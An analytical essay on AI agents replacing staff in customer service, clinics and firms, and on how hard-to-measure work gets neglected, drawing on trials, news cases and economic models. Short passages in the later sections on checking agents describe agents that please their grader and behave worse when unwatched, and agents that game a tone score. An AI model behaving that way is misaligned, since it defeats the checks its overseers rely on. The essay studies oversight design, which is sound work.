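About two-thirds of the total loss in ratings came from the chats that the agent finished alone. These chats took half as long as before, and customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem. The chats therefore did well on both scores from the bank example, even though customers rated them much lower.

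Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication lowered the ratings, since the agent apparently resolved the requests. Customers may also dislike talking to software. Someone who gets a refund twice as fast from software they don't enjoy talking to isn't obviously worse off, so the lower ratings may be a reasonable trade-off for some firms. But Alibaba could see that trade-off only because it asked customers for ratings.

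Handing an upset customer over to a person didn't repair the damage. Workers who took over from the AI agent wrote fewer messages when the customer was upset than when the agent was merely stuck (8.9 against 10.0), and they also asked for less information and offered fewer solutions. Their messages showed about as much empathy in both cases, as rated by a language model whose ratings the researchers checked against those of human readers. The software tended to detect upset customers late in the chat, and Wang and colleagues suggest that by then the workers thought the conversation could no longer be saved.

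The figures for upset customers probably overstate the harm. The researchers could match chats on things like the type of request and the customer's history, but not on whether the customer was about to get angry, so they were comparing customers who had become angry with customers who mostly hadn't. For the chats that the agent finished alone, the bias probably favors the agent, because those were likely to be easy requests that a person would also have handled well.

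The finding on repeat contacts is also only weakly reassuring. Across all standard chats, they rose by an estimated 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers averaged each worker's results by hour, but not when they averaged them by day. The trial lasted 17 days, only 17% of chats in the data had a rating, and the agent ran on 2024 technology. A newer agent might well be more pleasant to deal with. Ratings also don't reflect problems that customers don't know about, so we can't tell from the trial how often an agent would miss a fraud that a person would have caught.

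### Doctors and their notes

An AI scribe records a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. Doctors without one often type while the patient is talking, so this is where automating paperwork should be most likely to free people to care for others.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two AI scribes or neither for two months. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with having no scribe, while the other made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, time per note fell by 41 seconds for doctors with Nabla and by 18 seconds for doctors with no scribe. Each doctor saw about 35 patients a week, so the 23-second difference adds up to about 13 minutes a week. Doctors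 used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and the saving might have been larger if they had used them more.

Thirteen minutes saved across 35 patients would hardly be noticeable, but the doctors felt less burnt out and said the scribes helped them engage with patients. A doctor who doesn't have to type can look up and listen even if the appointment is no longer, so the minutes saved may be a poor measure of the benefit.

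A trial at the University of Wisconsin gave an AI scribe to 66 doctors and other practitioners in three randomly chosen waves. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports less exhaustion and less emotional distance from other people, but no significant rise in professional fulfilment. *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*, from the hospital group UW Health, reports that the scribe saved 30 minutes of documentation a day. Afshar and Baumann's (2026) slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, report a saving nearer 20 minutes with a few extreme values left out.

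The Wisconsin team also interviewed patients, who described their clinicians as more present and attentive and said the clinicians explained things more clearly and asked more open questions. But the team interviewed only 20 of the 856 patients it invited, and people who volunteer to talk about an AI scribe may not be typical.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, Rafi and colleagues, 2026) reports on observed appointments in Singapore. Clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the appointment when they used the scribe and 70% when they didn't. Appointments averaged 10.9 minutes with the scribe and 11.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages imply that clinicians looked at the patient for about 24 seconds longer with the scribe (roughly 8.4 minutes instead of 8.0). The nine clinicians were experienced users who chose which sessions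 were observed and knew they were being watched. Of the 39 patients surveyed, 27 agreed that the doctor had focused on them more.

Patients' ratings in emergency departments are also encouraging. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 82.0% of ratings for listening were top scores after visits with an AI scribe, compared with 76.6% after visits without one. However, patients were no more likely to recommend the department, and differences in staffing or crowding may have affected the scores.

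Clinicians' own reports are the most common evidence on attention, but they should be read with some caution. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that 263 clinicians reported giving patients more focused attention after 30 days with a scribe, but it had no comparison group. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians thought they were saving hours a week outside clinic time. According to computer logs, the heavier users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes. The two figures cover different people and different kinds of work, but clinicians who like a tool may well overestimate what it does for them, and they might overestimate their own attentiveness too.

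There is still no randomized comparison of how patients rated their doctors. UCLA has the data for one, since its patients routinely fill in surveys about whether the doctor listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), a trial registry entry, describes a plan to compare these scores between doctors with and without scribes, but listed no results as of January 2026.

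### Where the saved time went

Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports on a study of five US hospitals. About 1,800 clinicians with scribes spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and saw half a patient more a week than 6,770 colleagues without scribes. For a clinician with five full days of appointments, that is 80 minutes saved a week. If a visit takes half an hour, half a visit uses only 15 of those minutes, so the hospitals evidently didn't fill most of the time with extra patients.

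The other 65 minutes may have gone to existing patients, but the study doesn't report how they were used. Computer work outside normal hours didn't change significantly, so clinicians don't seem to have used the time to finish earlier. Most of the hospitals let clinicians decide whether to have a scribe, so those who chose one may have differed from those who didn't.

The University of California, San Francisco, found a somewhat larger increase of 0.8 patient visits a week, or 2.8%. Doctors' billable work rose by 5.8%, so they billed about 3% more per visit. They may have done more for each patient, or the scribe may have recorded work that they used to leave out of their notes. In Wisconsin, the scribe's notes matched the final billing codes better than human-written notes did. Scribes may therefore improve the work that brings in money as well as the work that patients notice.

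AI scribes in Wisconsin also replaced people. The number of clinicians there using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million, and the hospital group used part of the savings to reduce its budget. The human scribes lost most of this work, while the doctors kept their hours and had less to type. Clinics are a favourable test of the opposing view because doctors, unlike call handlers, are scarce and hard to replace.

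AI scribes also make mistakes. Doctors at UCLA said the drafts "occasionally" contained errors that mattered clinically, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. An omission is hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. If a patient mentions on the way out that she has stopped eating and the draft omits this, the doctor has to remember it unaided.

*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a review, describes a third randomized trial, which also found less burnout and shorter note-writing times. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the research and rates the certainty of the time savings as low. Its estimates are also consistent with no improvement in burnout at some clinics. Still, most of the studies that looked at attention to patients found improvement. Clinics are the best example so far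 of automation freeing people for care, though most of the evidence on care itself is weak.

### Klarna changes course

The best-known case of a company regretting its use of AI began with excellent scores. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service assistant in early 2024 using a model from OpenAI. It handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna's announcement, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff and satisfied customers as much as people did. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

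Even at the time, there were reasons to be careful with these figures. If the assistant took the easier two-thirds of chats, it should have got higher satisfaction scores than the people who handled the rest, so matching their scores would be a poor result. Repeat inquiries can also fall because customers give up. And the figures covered only a month, so some customers wouldn't yet have had a second bill, let alone a dispute about one.

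In May 2025, about 15 months after the launch, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes him as saying that "what you end up having is lower quality." After more than a year without hiring, Klarna now wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

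Klarna may have hit its targets while something unmeasured got worse, but Siemiatkowski doesn't say in his published remarks what got worse or how Klarna noticed. By quality he might have meant patience with upset customers, or the accuracy of answers about refunds, which is easy to measure.

Klarna did not return to its old approach to customer service. It planned for people to log in and work remotely when they chose, much as Uber drivers do. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that it hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced staff who still answered customers. Newswav's *Klarna’s AI replaced 700 workers. It now wants some of them back* says only two had started. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still wasn't replacing other employees who left. March's (2025) *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*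 reports that Siemiatkowski clarified later that month that the company wasn't abandoning AI.

The new staff were therefore meant to replace outsourced workers, not the assistant. Klarna had outsourced more of its work during leaner times, according to The Star. Cheap outsourcing may therefore explain some of the lower quality, and his complaint about cost would apply to it as much as to AI.

### Commonwealth Bank and Ford

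In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. It told staff that the system had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, the bank apologized, said it hadn't properly considered everything relevant to its business, and let the 45 people keep their jobs.

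The bank's figure didn't obviously justify the cuts. If each call took ten minutes, 2,000 calls a week would be 333 hours of work, enough for about nine full-time staff. The calls would have had to last nearly an hour each to keep 45 people busy. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but it seems to have read too much into a number that showed the new system was working.

This mistake could be found from call volumes, overtime and queues, which are all easy to count, unlike kindness. The staff who had to answer the phones could see the problem at once, and their union had a reason to object and somewhere to take its objection. If the staff had already left, the bank's figures might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

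Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers (Bussewitz, 2026). The AI tools it had deployed for quality control hadn't performed as well as expected. A Ford spokesperson told the Associated Press that AI, combined with its engineers' expertise, had been an important part of the company's quality gains.

Some accounts went further, such as Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, whose headline says Ford was bringing them back. The Associated Press account doesn't say that AI had replaced 350 engineers, and the people Ford promoted had never left. It also doesn't give a figure that had made the tools look good, or say when Ford introduced them, so we can't tell how long the problem took to surface. Ford had an advantage over a help desk in noticing problems, because badly built cars tend to come back to the dealer.

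Veteran engineers probably do many things that aren't on any checklist, such as recognizing a rattle from an earlier car model. If the tools missed faults of that kind, Ford's experience would support the claim about tacit duties. But the tools may instead have been bad at finding ordinary defects.

### Was it neglect?

A company that brings people back after automating their work has usually found that something went wrong, which can happen for many reasons. Neglect of hard-to-measure work explains the reversal only if the AI did well on what the company measured and badly on something else that mattered.

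Ford's tools apparently fell short at quality control, the job Ford had given them. That fits the simpler explanation that the AI wasn't good enough yet. A better model might solve the problem without anyone changing how they measure quality. Similarly, when Alibaba's agent got stuck on a task in a chat, the monitoring software detected it and a person finished the task, with no clear loss in ratings.

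Commonwealth Bank's problem was most likely too many calls. The AI system may have handled the calls it took well while customers rang about other things. By the union's account, the bank would have needed the 45 staff even if the system had shown every caller as much care as they did. The bank planned poorly, and the same plan would have been just as poor if it had introduced a new website instead of an AI system.

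Klarna fits the claim best, because its published scores were good and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later complained about quality. But its cuts also had other causes. Gizmodo reports that its workforce fell from 3,800 to 2,000 and that Siemiatkowski attributed this to "natural attrition", meaning Klarna didn't replace people who left. A company that stops hiring for a year can lose experienced people in every department, which may make service worse whether or not it uses an AI assistant.

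Companies also have reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors may prefer to hear that a firm is cutting jobs because of new technology rather than because business is bad. Bussewitz notes that some of the cuts companies link to AI are meant to free up money for developing or deploying it. In those cases AI is the reason for the cuts, but it isn't doing the work of the people who left. If service then gets worse, the most likely reason is that there are fewer staff.

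Of the three reversals, only Klarna's is a possible example of the pattern. The other two have simpler explanations. The Alibaba trial is better evidence than any of them because it had a control group and recorded speed, repeat contacts and satisfaction for the same chats. It found the pattern on a small scale, with lower satisfaction in chats that looked fine on speed and repeat contacts.

### Surveys of regret

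Few cases are public, but surveys may provide broader evidence. Robert Half, a staffing firm, asked hiring managers in fields such as finance, law and healthcare about job cuts linked to AI. Some said they had since hired people to do the same or similar work because the jobs needed human oversight, relationship management or quality control, Bussewitz reports.

Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it benefits if companies hear that rehiring is normal. Careerminds, which has also surveyed managers about layoffs they regret, sells outplacement services, which help laid-off workers look for new jobs. It benefits if companies see layoffs as risky and in need of expert handling. Either firm could influence its results without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask, how to word the question and which answer to put in the headline.

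An impartial survey would still have trouble measuring neglect. Managers may regret a layoff because the software was late, demand picked up or the remaining staff were furious. A manager who cut ten people and rehired one may give the same answer as a manager who rehired all ten. Managers also can't regret losses they don't know about, so one who hasn't noticed that an AI agent is letting more customers fall for scams might report that everything is going well.

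The expert comments in the article have the same limits. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says companies often miss "invisible work" such as sensing people's moods or building trust within a team. Her description is close to the definition of a tacit duty, and it plausibly explains why some companies rehire. But it is her interpretation, and the article gives no measurements of how much invisible work the companies lost.

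### The cases nobody hears about

Companies don't always announce that they have reversed job cuts. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that shareholders may have loved the original cuts, which gives managers a reason to reverse them quietly. So there are probably more reversals than the news suggests. But there are probably also many companies where AI replaced some staff and nothing much went wrong, and reporters have less reason to write about those.

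Suppose 200 firms replace staff with AI agents. It goes well in 160 of them. In 20 the agents plainly fail, and in the other 20 they meet every target while something unmeasured gets worse. If the news covers ten of the plain failures, one of the hidden ones and none of the successes, a reader may conclude that replacing staff usually goes wrong, when it went well in four firms out of five, and that hidden losses are rare, when they make up half of the failures.

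These numbers are invented, but the real record probably has both biases. That makes it a bad guide to how often AI fails, and a worse one to how often it fails by neglecting what is hard to measure. Collecting more news stories wouldn't help much, because new ones would come from the same kinds of firms.

Early published results are biased toward success. Klarna published its figures after one month, which was long enough to show savings but too short to show many possible problems. A company with bad figures at that point would probably have waited or published nothing.

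The trials are less affected by this, because Alibaba and the hospitals decided who would get the technology before they knew the results. They aren't entirely free of it, because one author of the Alibaba trial works for the company, the hospitals ran their trials on their own staff, and organizations that expect an embarrassing result can decline to take part.

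## Does the neglect spread across an organization, or do firms correct it?

In Alibaba's trial, ratings fell only in the chats that the AI agent worked on. But the trial lasted 17 days, and neglect would probably take months or years to spread through an organization. It could spread if senior managers moved money and attention towards the units with good measured results, or if junior staff lost the routine work through which they learn judgement. It could also spread if a firm recorded what its experts know to train an AI system, then failed to replace the experts when they left.

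### Money and attention

Suppose the bank's help desk has a chart showing that calls are getting shorter and fewer customers ring back. The branches have no such figures, although their staff may have spent the month patiently helping confused customers. They can offer only anecdotes when senior managers set the next budget.

This is easy to imagine, but there is little direct evidence for it, because researchers would need a firm's internal budgets from before and after it deployed AI agents. The closest work is a theory of how managers divide their attention. Manthei and Sliwka (2018), in *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, model a manager who has $T$ hours to judge $n$ employees on several tasks. The manager wants to estimate each employee's contribution to profit as accurately as possible. The best time to spend on task $j$, for each employee, is

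$$t_j = \frac{b_j}{\sum_{k \le m} b_k}\left(\frac{T}{n} + m\,\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_a^2}\right) - \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_a^2}$$

where $b_j$ is how much the task matters to profit, $m$ is the number of tasks worth watching at all, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is how unreliable an hour of watching is, and $\sigma_a^2$ is how much results vary for reasons other than effort. Suppose the last two are equal, the manager has four hours per employee, and three tasks matter to profit in the ratio 10 : 3 : 1. The manager should spend about 3.6 hours on the first task, 0.4 hours on the second and none on the third.

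So even a conscientious manager will ignore work that adds little to profit, with or without AI agents. But the same formula also supports the opposing view. If software reported the results of the biggest task without taking any of the manager's time, the manager could spend 3.5 hours on the second task and half an hour on the third, which used to get none. Good numbers from the help desk could free managers to visit the branches. We don't know whether managers use the time this way or spend it studying the help desk's numbers.

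### Fewer beginners

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of beginners' work the "missing junior loop". In the simpler version of their model, the stock of human experience $S_{nm}$ changes over time according to

$$\dot{S}_{nm} = T_m + T_{sim} - d\,S_{nm}$$

where $T_m$ is the time people spend on measurable work, $T_{sim}$ is the time they spend practising in simulations, and $d$ is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/d$. If AI agents take over half of the measurable work and nobody practises in simulations, experience eventually halves. At a given wage, the cost of checking an agent's work then doubles.

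The decline would be slow. If 10% of experience is lost each year, a fifth of the original stock is gone after five years and about a third after ten. A firm would see the savings from automation immediately but notice the shortage of judgement much later.

The model makes an important omission by assuming that people learn from measurable work and simulations but not from hard-to-measure work. A junior handler could take bereavement calls all year and learn nothing. If handlers learned as much from an hour of those calls as from an hour of lost-card calls, swapping one for the other would leave the stock of experience unchanged. They probably learn something from bereavement calls, but less than from lost-card calls, where beginners can make mistakes more safely. The loss of experience should therefore be worst where firms stop hiring beginners altogether instead of giving them different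 work.

There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study first released in August 2025, use records from the US payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

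$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025, while experienced workers show no comparable gap. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where people mostly work back and forth with it.

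Catalini and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as direct evidence of the missing junior loop. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they describe a pattern and don't estimate what AI caused. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts their main regression estimate from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach. The gap is also much smaller in a government survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, against 13 in the payroll data. Some of the decline only reversed a pandemic boom in exposed occupations. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, and the first 13 returned it to its pre-pandemic level.

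### Interest rates or AI?

The main rival explanation is that central banks raised interest rates in 2022. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of being on unemployment benefits began rising in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. The rise tracked US interest rates. Once the researchers accounted for these occupations' greater sensitivity to rates, AI exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more.

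Unemployment claims miss graduates who never got a first job, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered AI-exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes, but this gap also opened before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT, graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do found work faster, which is hard to explain if AI was making their skills worthless.

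Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect employment in general but explain the extra fall in entry-level hiring poorly. In their payroll data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate. That measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how office work responded in 2022. The better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

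ProMarket attributes the overall fall in Swedish job postings to interest rate rises, which Sweden's central bank began seven months before ChatGPT's release, but concludes that AI is changing who gets hired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts.

Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, because they could see which firms had adopted AI. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records. Early-career jobs had declined in these occupations, but the firms that adopted AI did not cause the decline. This is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline. But the records end in December 2024, when workers were mostly using chatbots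 and few firms had AI agents that could do a junior's job.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in US graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. But this doesn't show whether occupations exposed to AI are training enough beginners. A graduate who wanted to be an accountant and now manages a restaurant counts as employed, even though they aren't learning accounting skills such as spotting a suspicious invoice.

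The cause of the shortage of beginners matters to the spread of neglect mainly because it affects how long the shortage will last. Hiring should recover if high interest rates caused the shortage, but may not if AI did. Either way, firms may not feel the shortage for years. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes figures from the job site Indeed showing that 30% of applications for entry-level jobs in May 2026 came from people with at least ten years' experience. A firm that can hire such people has little reason to train a beginner, especially since a competitor may poach anyone it trains.

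None of these studies measured judgement, so we can only guess whether hiring fewer beginners will leave firms short of it. AI may teach beginners some of what they used to learn from routine work, as an AI assistant seems to have done for new support workers. But those workers still dealt with customers themselves, and beginners can't learn from a firm's software if it doesn't hire them.

### Recording what experts know

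When an expert corrects an AI agent's work, the firm can train the next version of the agent on those corrections. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", because experts help to automate their own work by checking the agent's. An expert could refuse to do the checking, but somebody else with similar knowledge would probably do it for the pay.

The assistant trained on the best support workers' chats showed that firms can record some expertise. There is much less evidence that firms then let that expertise disappear. In that study, and at Taobao, the best workers were still there to notice new problems.

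Recordings can go out of date. Suppose the bank trains an agent on calls in which its best handlers caught fraudsters, then doesn't replace those handlers when they retire. The agent may be excellent at catching the scams in those calls, and it will also score highly if the bank tests it on other calls from the same years. But nobody is left to notice that fraudsters have since changed their story.

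Firms don't seem to be discarding experts on a large scale yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, even after controlling for education. The codifier's curse is also more an argument than a theoretical result, because Catalini and colleagues leave this feedback out of their core model to keep the model manageable.

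### When it pays not to check

A firm may know that it should check its agents' work and still not do so, because others will bear the losses from mistakes. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will deploy unchecked agents whenever they expect their own losses from failure to be smaller than the cost of checking.

In the version where the bank's agent saves £5 a call but misses 80 frauds in 100,000 calls, at £10,000 each, the losses average £8 a call. Suppose the bank could prevent them all by spending £3 a call on checks. The agent would then produce a net gain of £2 a call instead of a net loss of £3. But if the bank bears only a quarter of the fraud losses, it makes £5 − £2 = £3 a call without the checks, compared with £2 with them. It makes more money by not checking, although its customers lose more than it gains.

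The bank would choose to check if it bore more than 37.5% of the losses. Since October 2024, British rules have required banks to refund most people tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. A half share would be enough to make the checks worthwhile in this example. So a rule about who pays for losses can protect customers without anyone measuring how attentive the agent is.

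Across the economy, Catalini and colleagues write the amount of harmful unchecked work as

$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)\,L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work agents do, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can afford to check, and $\tau$ is how closely agents follow what people want, from 0 to 1. If $\tau$ is 0.9 and people can check 60% of the work, 4% of it is harmful and unchecked. Multiplying the two shares assumes that agents go wrong equally often in checked and unchecked work. An agent that has learned to please its grader might go wrong more often when nobody is grading, which would make the true figure higher.

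The argument combines proofs with assumptions that nobody has tested.

| Step | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| As agents improve, people do less measurable work | Assumption; US payroll data are consistent with it for young workers |
| People learn to check from measurable work and simulations only | Assumption |
| With less experience, people can afford to check less | Proof from the assumptions |
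| Firms deploy agents even where they can't afford to check | Assumption |
| Unchecked work that departs from what people want uses up resources and produces nothing of value | Assumption |
| AI checkers share the agents' blind spots | Assumption; models in Epoch AI's tests preferred their own output to better human work |
| A bigger budget for checking means that people check more | Proof from the assumptions |
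| Making firms liable for harm leads them to set a bigger budget | Economic reasoning, without a proof |

The proofs are short, and most readers would accept their conclusions without them. The disagreement is over how large the effects are, and the model has no data that could settle it. One of the paper's examples shows that firms sometimes bear the losses from such mistakes themselves. In 2021 the property company Zillow was using an algorithm to help price the houses it bought, and it overpaid for many of them. It lost money when it sold them and closed that business the same year.

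### How the harm comes back to the firm

Zillow found out quickly because it had to sell the houses. A firm's incentive to prevent a harm depends on the size of the harm $H$, the chance $p$ that someone traces it to the firm, the share $s$ that the firm then has to pay, and the delay $t$ in years. At an interest rate $r$, the expected cost to the firm today is

$$\frac{p\,s\,H}{(1+r)^t}$$

Suppose a car has a fault that costs £1,000 to repair, and there is a 90% chance that the owner brings it back under warranty, on average after two years. At an interest rate of 8%, the fault costs the maker about £770 in today's money. Now suppose bad pension advice costs a client £10,000, but there is only a 10% chance that the client traces the loss to the adviser, twenty years later. At the same interest rate, that costs the adviser's firm about £210, even if it has to pay the whole loss. The adviser's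 firm therefore has less reason to prevent the larger harm than the carmaker has to prevent the smaller one. The manager responsible for the advice will also probably have left by the time the client traces the loss.

This gives some predictions about where neglect should last.

| Harm | How it comes back to the firm | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly built cars | Warranty claims, within a few years | The firm corrects it, as Ford seems to have done |
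| Curt service, with competitors nearby | Customers leave, often without saying why | Slow correction |
| Missed fraud that the bank must refund | Refunds, often within weeks | Fairly quick correction |
| Missed fraud that the bank needn't refund | Mostly it doesn't | Neglect lasts |
| Wrong decisions about benefits | Appeals, one person at a time | Neglect lasts until a court or inquiry steps in, as with Robodebt |
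| Bad long-term advice | Claims decades later, if ever | Neglect lasts |
| Beginners who never learn judgement | A shortage of experts that all firms share | Neglect lasts |

Competition helps only customers who can leave and know they have a reason to. A widow whose call was handled badly may not know that a good handler would have told her about money she was entitled to. If she doesn't, a competitor can't win her business by offering that help.

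### Trusting managers to judge

If the bank can't score patience, it can let managers reward the handlers they think are patient. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy studied such promises in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994). The difficulty is that a handler can't take the bank to court for failing to notice her patience. She will believe in the bonus only if breaking the promise would cost the bank more than paying it, which requires

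$$b \le \frac{\pi - \pi_0}{r}$$

Here $b$ is the bonus, $\pi$ is the bank's yearly profit from her while she trusts it, $\pi_0$ is its yearly profit if she stops trusting it and it has to rely on scores alone, and $r$ is the yearly rate at which the bank discounts future profits.

Suppose her trust is worth £400 a year to the bank and $r$ is 20%. The bank can credibly promise her up to £2,000. Now it buys software that scores patience moderately well. Because the bank can manage better without her trust than before, keeping it is worth only £100 a year, and the largest bonus the bank can credibly promise falls to £500. A better score can therefore make things worse by weakening a promise that rewarded what the score still doesn't measure. But the same paper shows that scores and judgement can also work together, and that combining them is sometimes profitable when using either alone would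 not be.

Manthei and Sliwka point out that this theory mostly concerns owners who pay bonuses with their own money. In a large firm, a supervisor usually judges the employee and the firm pays the bonus. A supervisor who has seen little of someone's work has good reason to give a rating close to their prior expectation, so ratings bunch together and extra effort earns little. The problem gets worse as the supervisor's team grows. If a bank removes supervisors when AI agents take over the routine calls, each remaining supervisor may know less about who is good with frightened callers.

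### A German bank measures more

Manthei and Sliwka also analysed an experiment at a German retail bank with more than 250 branches. Each branch manager divided a bonus pool among the staff. Managers knew the branch's total profit but had no access to figures on how much each employee had contributed. In 2003 the bank chose 23 branches, largely at random, and for the last six months of the year their managers could see each employee's contribution in every product category. The managers used these figures to set targets and divide the bonuses.

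Staff in those branches arranged about 10% more customer appointments, and profit rose by about 2%. Profit from loans, which made up more than 90% of the total, didn't change overall, so the gains came from products that earned the bank less. Profit from investment products rose by about 18% and from savings plans by about 42%, although news that the government might end a subsidy for these plans had also pushed up demand.

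This is evidence that measurement doesn't always cause neglect. Managers had apparently been watching loans and overlooking the smaller products, much as the formula for their attention predicts. Once managers had figures for everything, staff had a reason to work on those products. The bank later introduced the system everywhere and was still using something similar more than 14 years on.

The results were less encouraging in small branches, where the same people sold everything. Profit from investment products rose by about 28% in branches with six or fewer staff, but profit from loans fell by nearly 3%, and total profit didn't rise. Manthei and Sliwka suggest that staff spent more time inviting customers in to discuss investments, which left less time for customers who came in on their own, such as to ask about a loan. This is another example of the multitask problem. Loans didn't suffer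 in larger branches, where staff could specialize.

Some staff also seem to have delayed sales until the new system would count them. They heard about the system two months before it started and began making more appointments straight away, but profits rose only once the bank was tracking employees individually.

All of these figures concern profit. The neglected products were easy to measure, but the bank hadn't given managers the numbers. Nobody measured whether customers got good advice, and Manthei and Sliwka acknowledge that staff could have sold people investments with unsuitable risks. The bank did track cancellations, which would have caught some of this. Wells Fargo shows what can happen when branch staff have sales targets and nobody tracks whether customers wanted the products they got.

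The managers in the experiment could still use their own judgement, and their figures covered nearly everything the bank sold. If the bank had measured only investment products, the shift away from loans might have been much larger. A help desk that measures speed and repeat calls is closer to that partial system than to the one the bank tested.

### Software that scores tone

AI could fill some of the gaps by scoring things that used to be too expensive to measure. A language model can rate the agent's tone in all of the bank's 100,000 monthly calls, or judge whether the caller sounded confused. The bank could then add these ratings to the agent's score.

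The bank might not learn much from a tone score, however, because AI agents already sound kind. If an agent gets 95% for tone on nearly every call, the bank can't use the score to tell whether the agent helped the widow or was only polite to her. Scoring whether the agent detected a problem that the caller hadn't mentioned would be more useful, but the scoring model has to detect the problem too.

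That is difficult if the two models have similar weaknesses. Suppose an agent misses 10 frauds out of 100, and a second model checks its work. If the checker also misses one fraud in ten, but its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about one of the 100 gets past both. If it misses the same frauds as the agent, all ten do.

The score would also become a target. If the bank trains or chooses agents by their tone scores, it will get agents that do whatever the scoring model rates highly, such as apologizing often. The bank can revise the score as new problems appear, but only after someone notices what the old score missed. A safer use is to have the software pick out calls for people to listen to, and to keep its ratings out of the agent's training and the staff's bonuses. The agent then has no reason to try to raise its ratings, and the software's mistakes waste some of a listener's time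 rather than changing how the agent treats every caller.

### Listening to a sample

Random checks by experts don't require a formula for good service, and an agent can't prepare for them if it doesn't know which calls the experts will choose. They work well for common problems. If the agent is too abrupt in one call out of 20, an expert who listens to 100 random calls will hear roughly five abrupt ones.

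Random samples work badly for rare errors. If the agent misses 80 frauds in 100,000 calls, a random sample of 1,000 will contain 0.8 of them on average and has a 45% chance of containing none. The listener also has to recognize the fraud from the call alone. The bank could do better by sampling from calls in which the customer sent a large sum to somebody new. If there are 2,000 such calls a month and they include all 80 missed frauds, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 40.

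But the bank can target a problem this way only if it already suspects the problem exists, so it should keep part of the sample random to look for problems nobody has thought of. It can also work backwards from known harm, for example by listening to the earlier calls of every customer who later reports a fraud. That catches problems whose effects take weeks to appear, which the expert would otherwise have to guess at.

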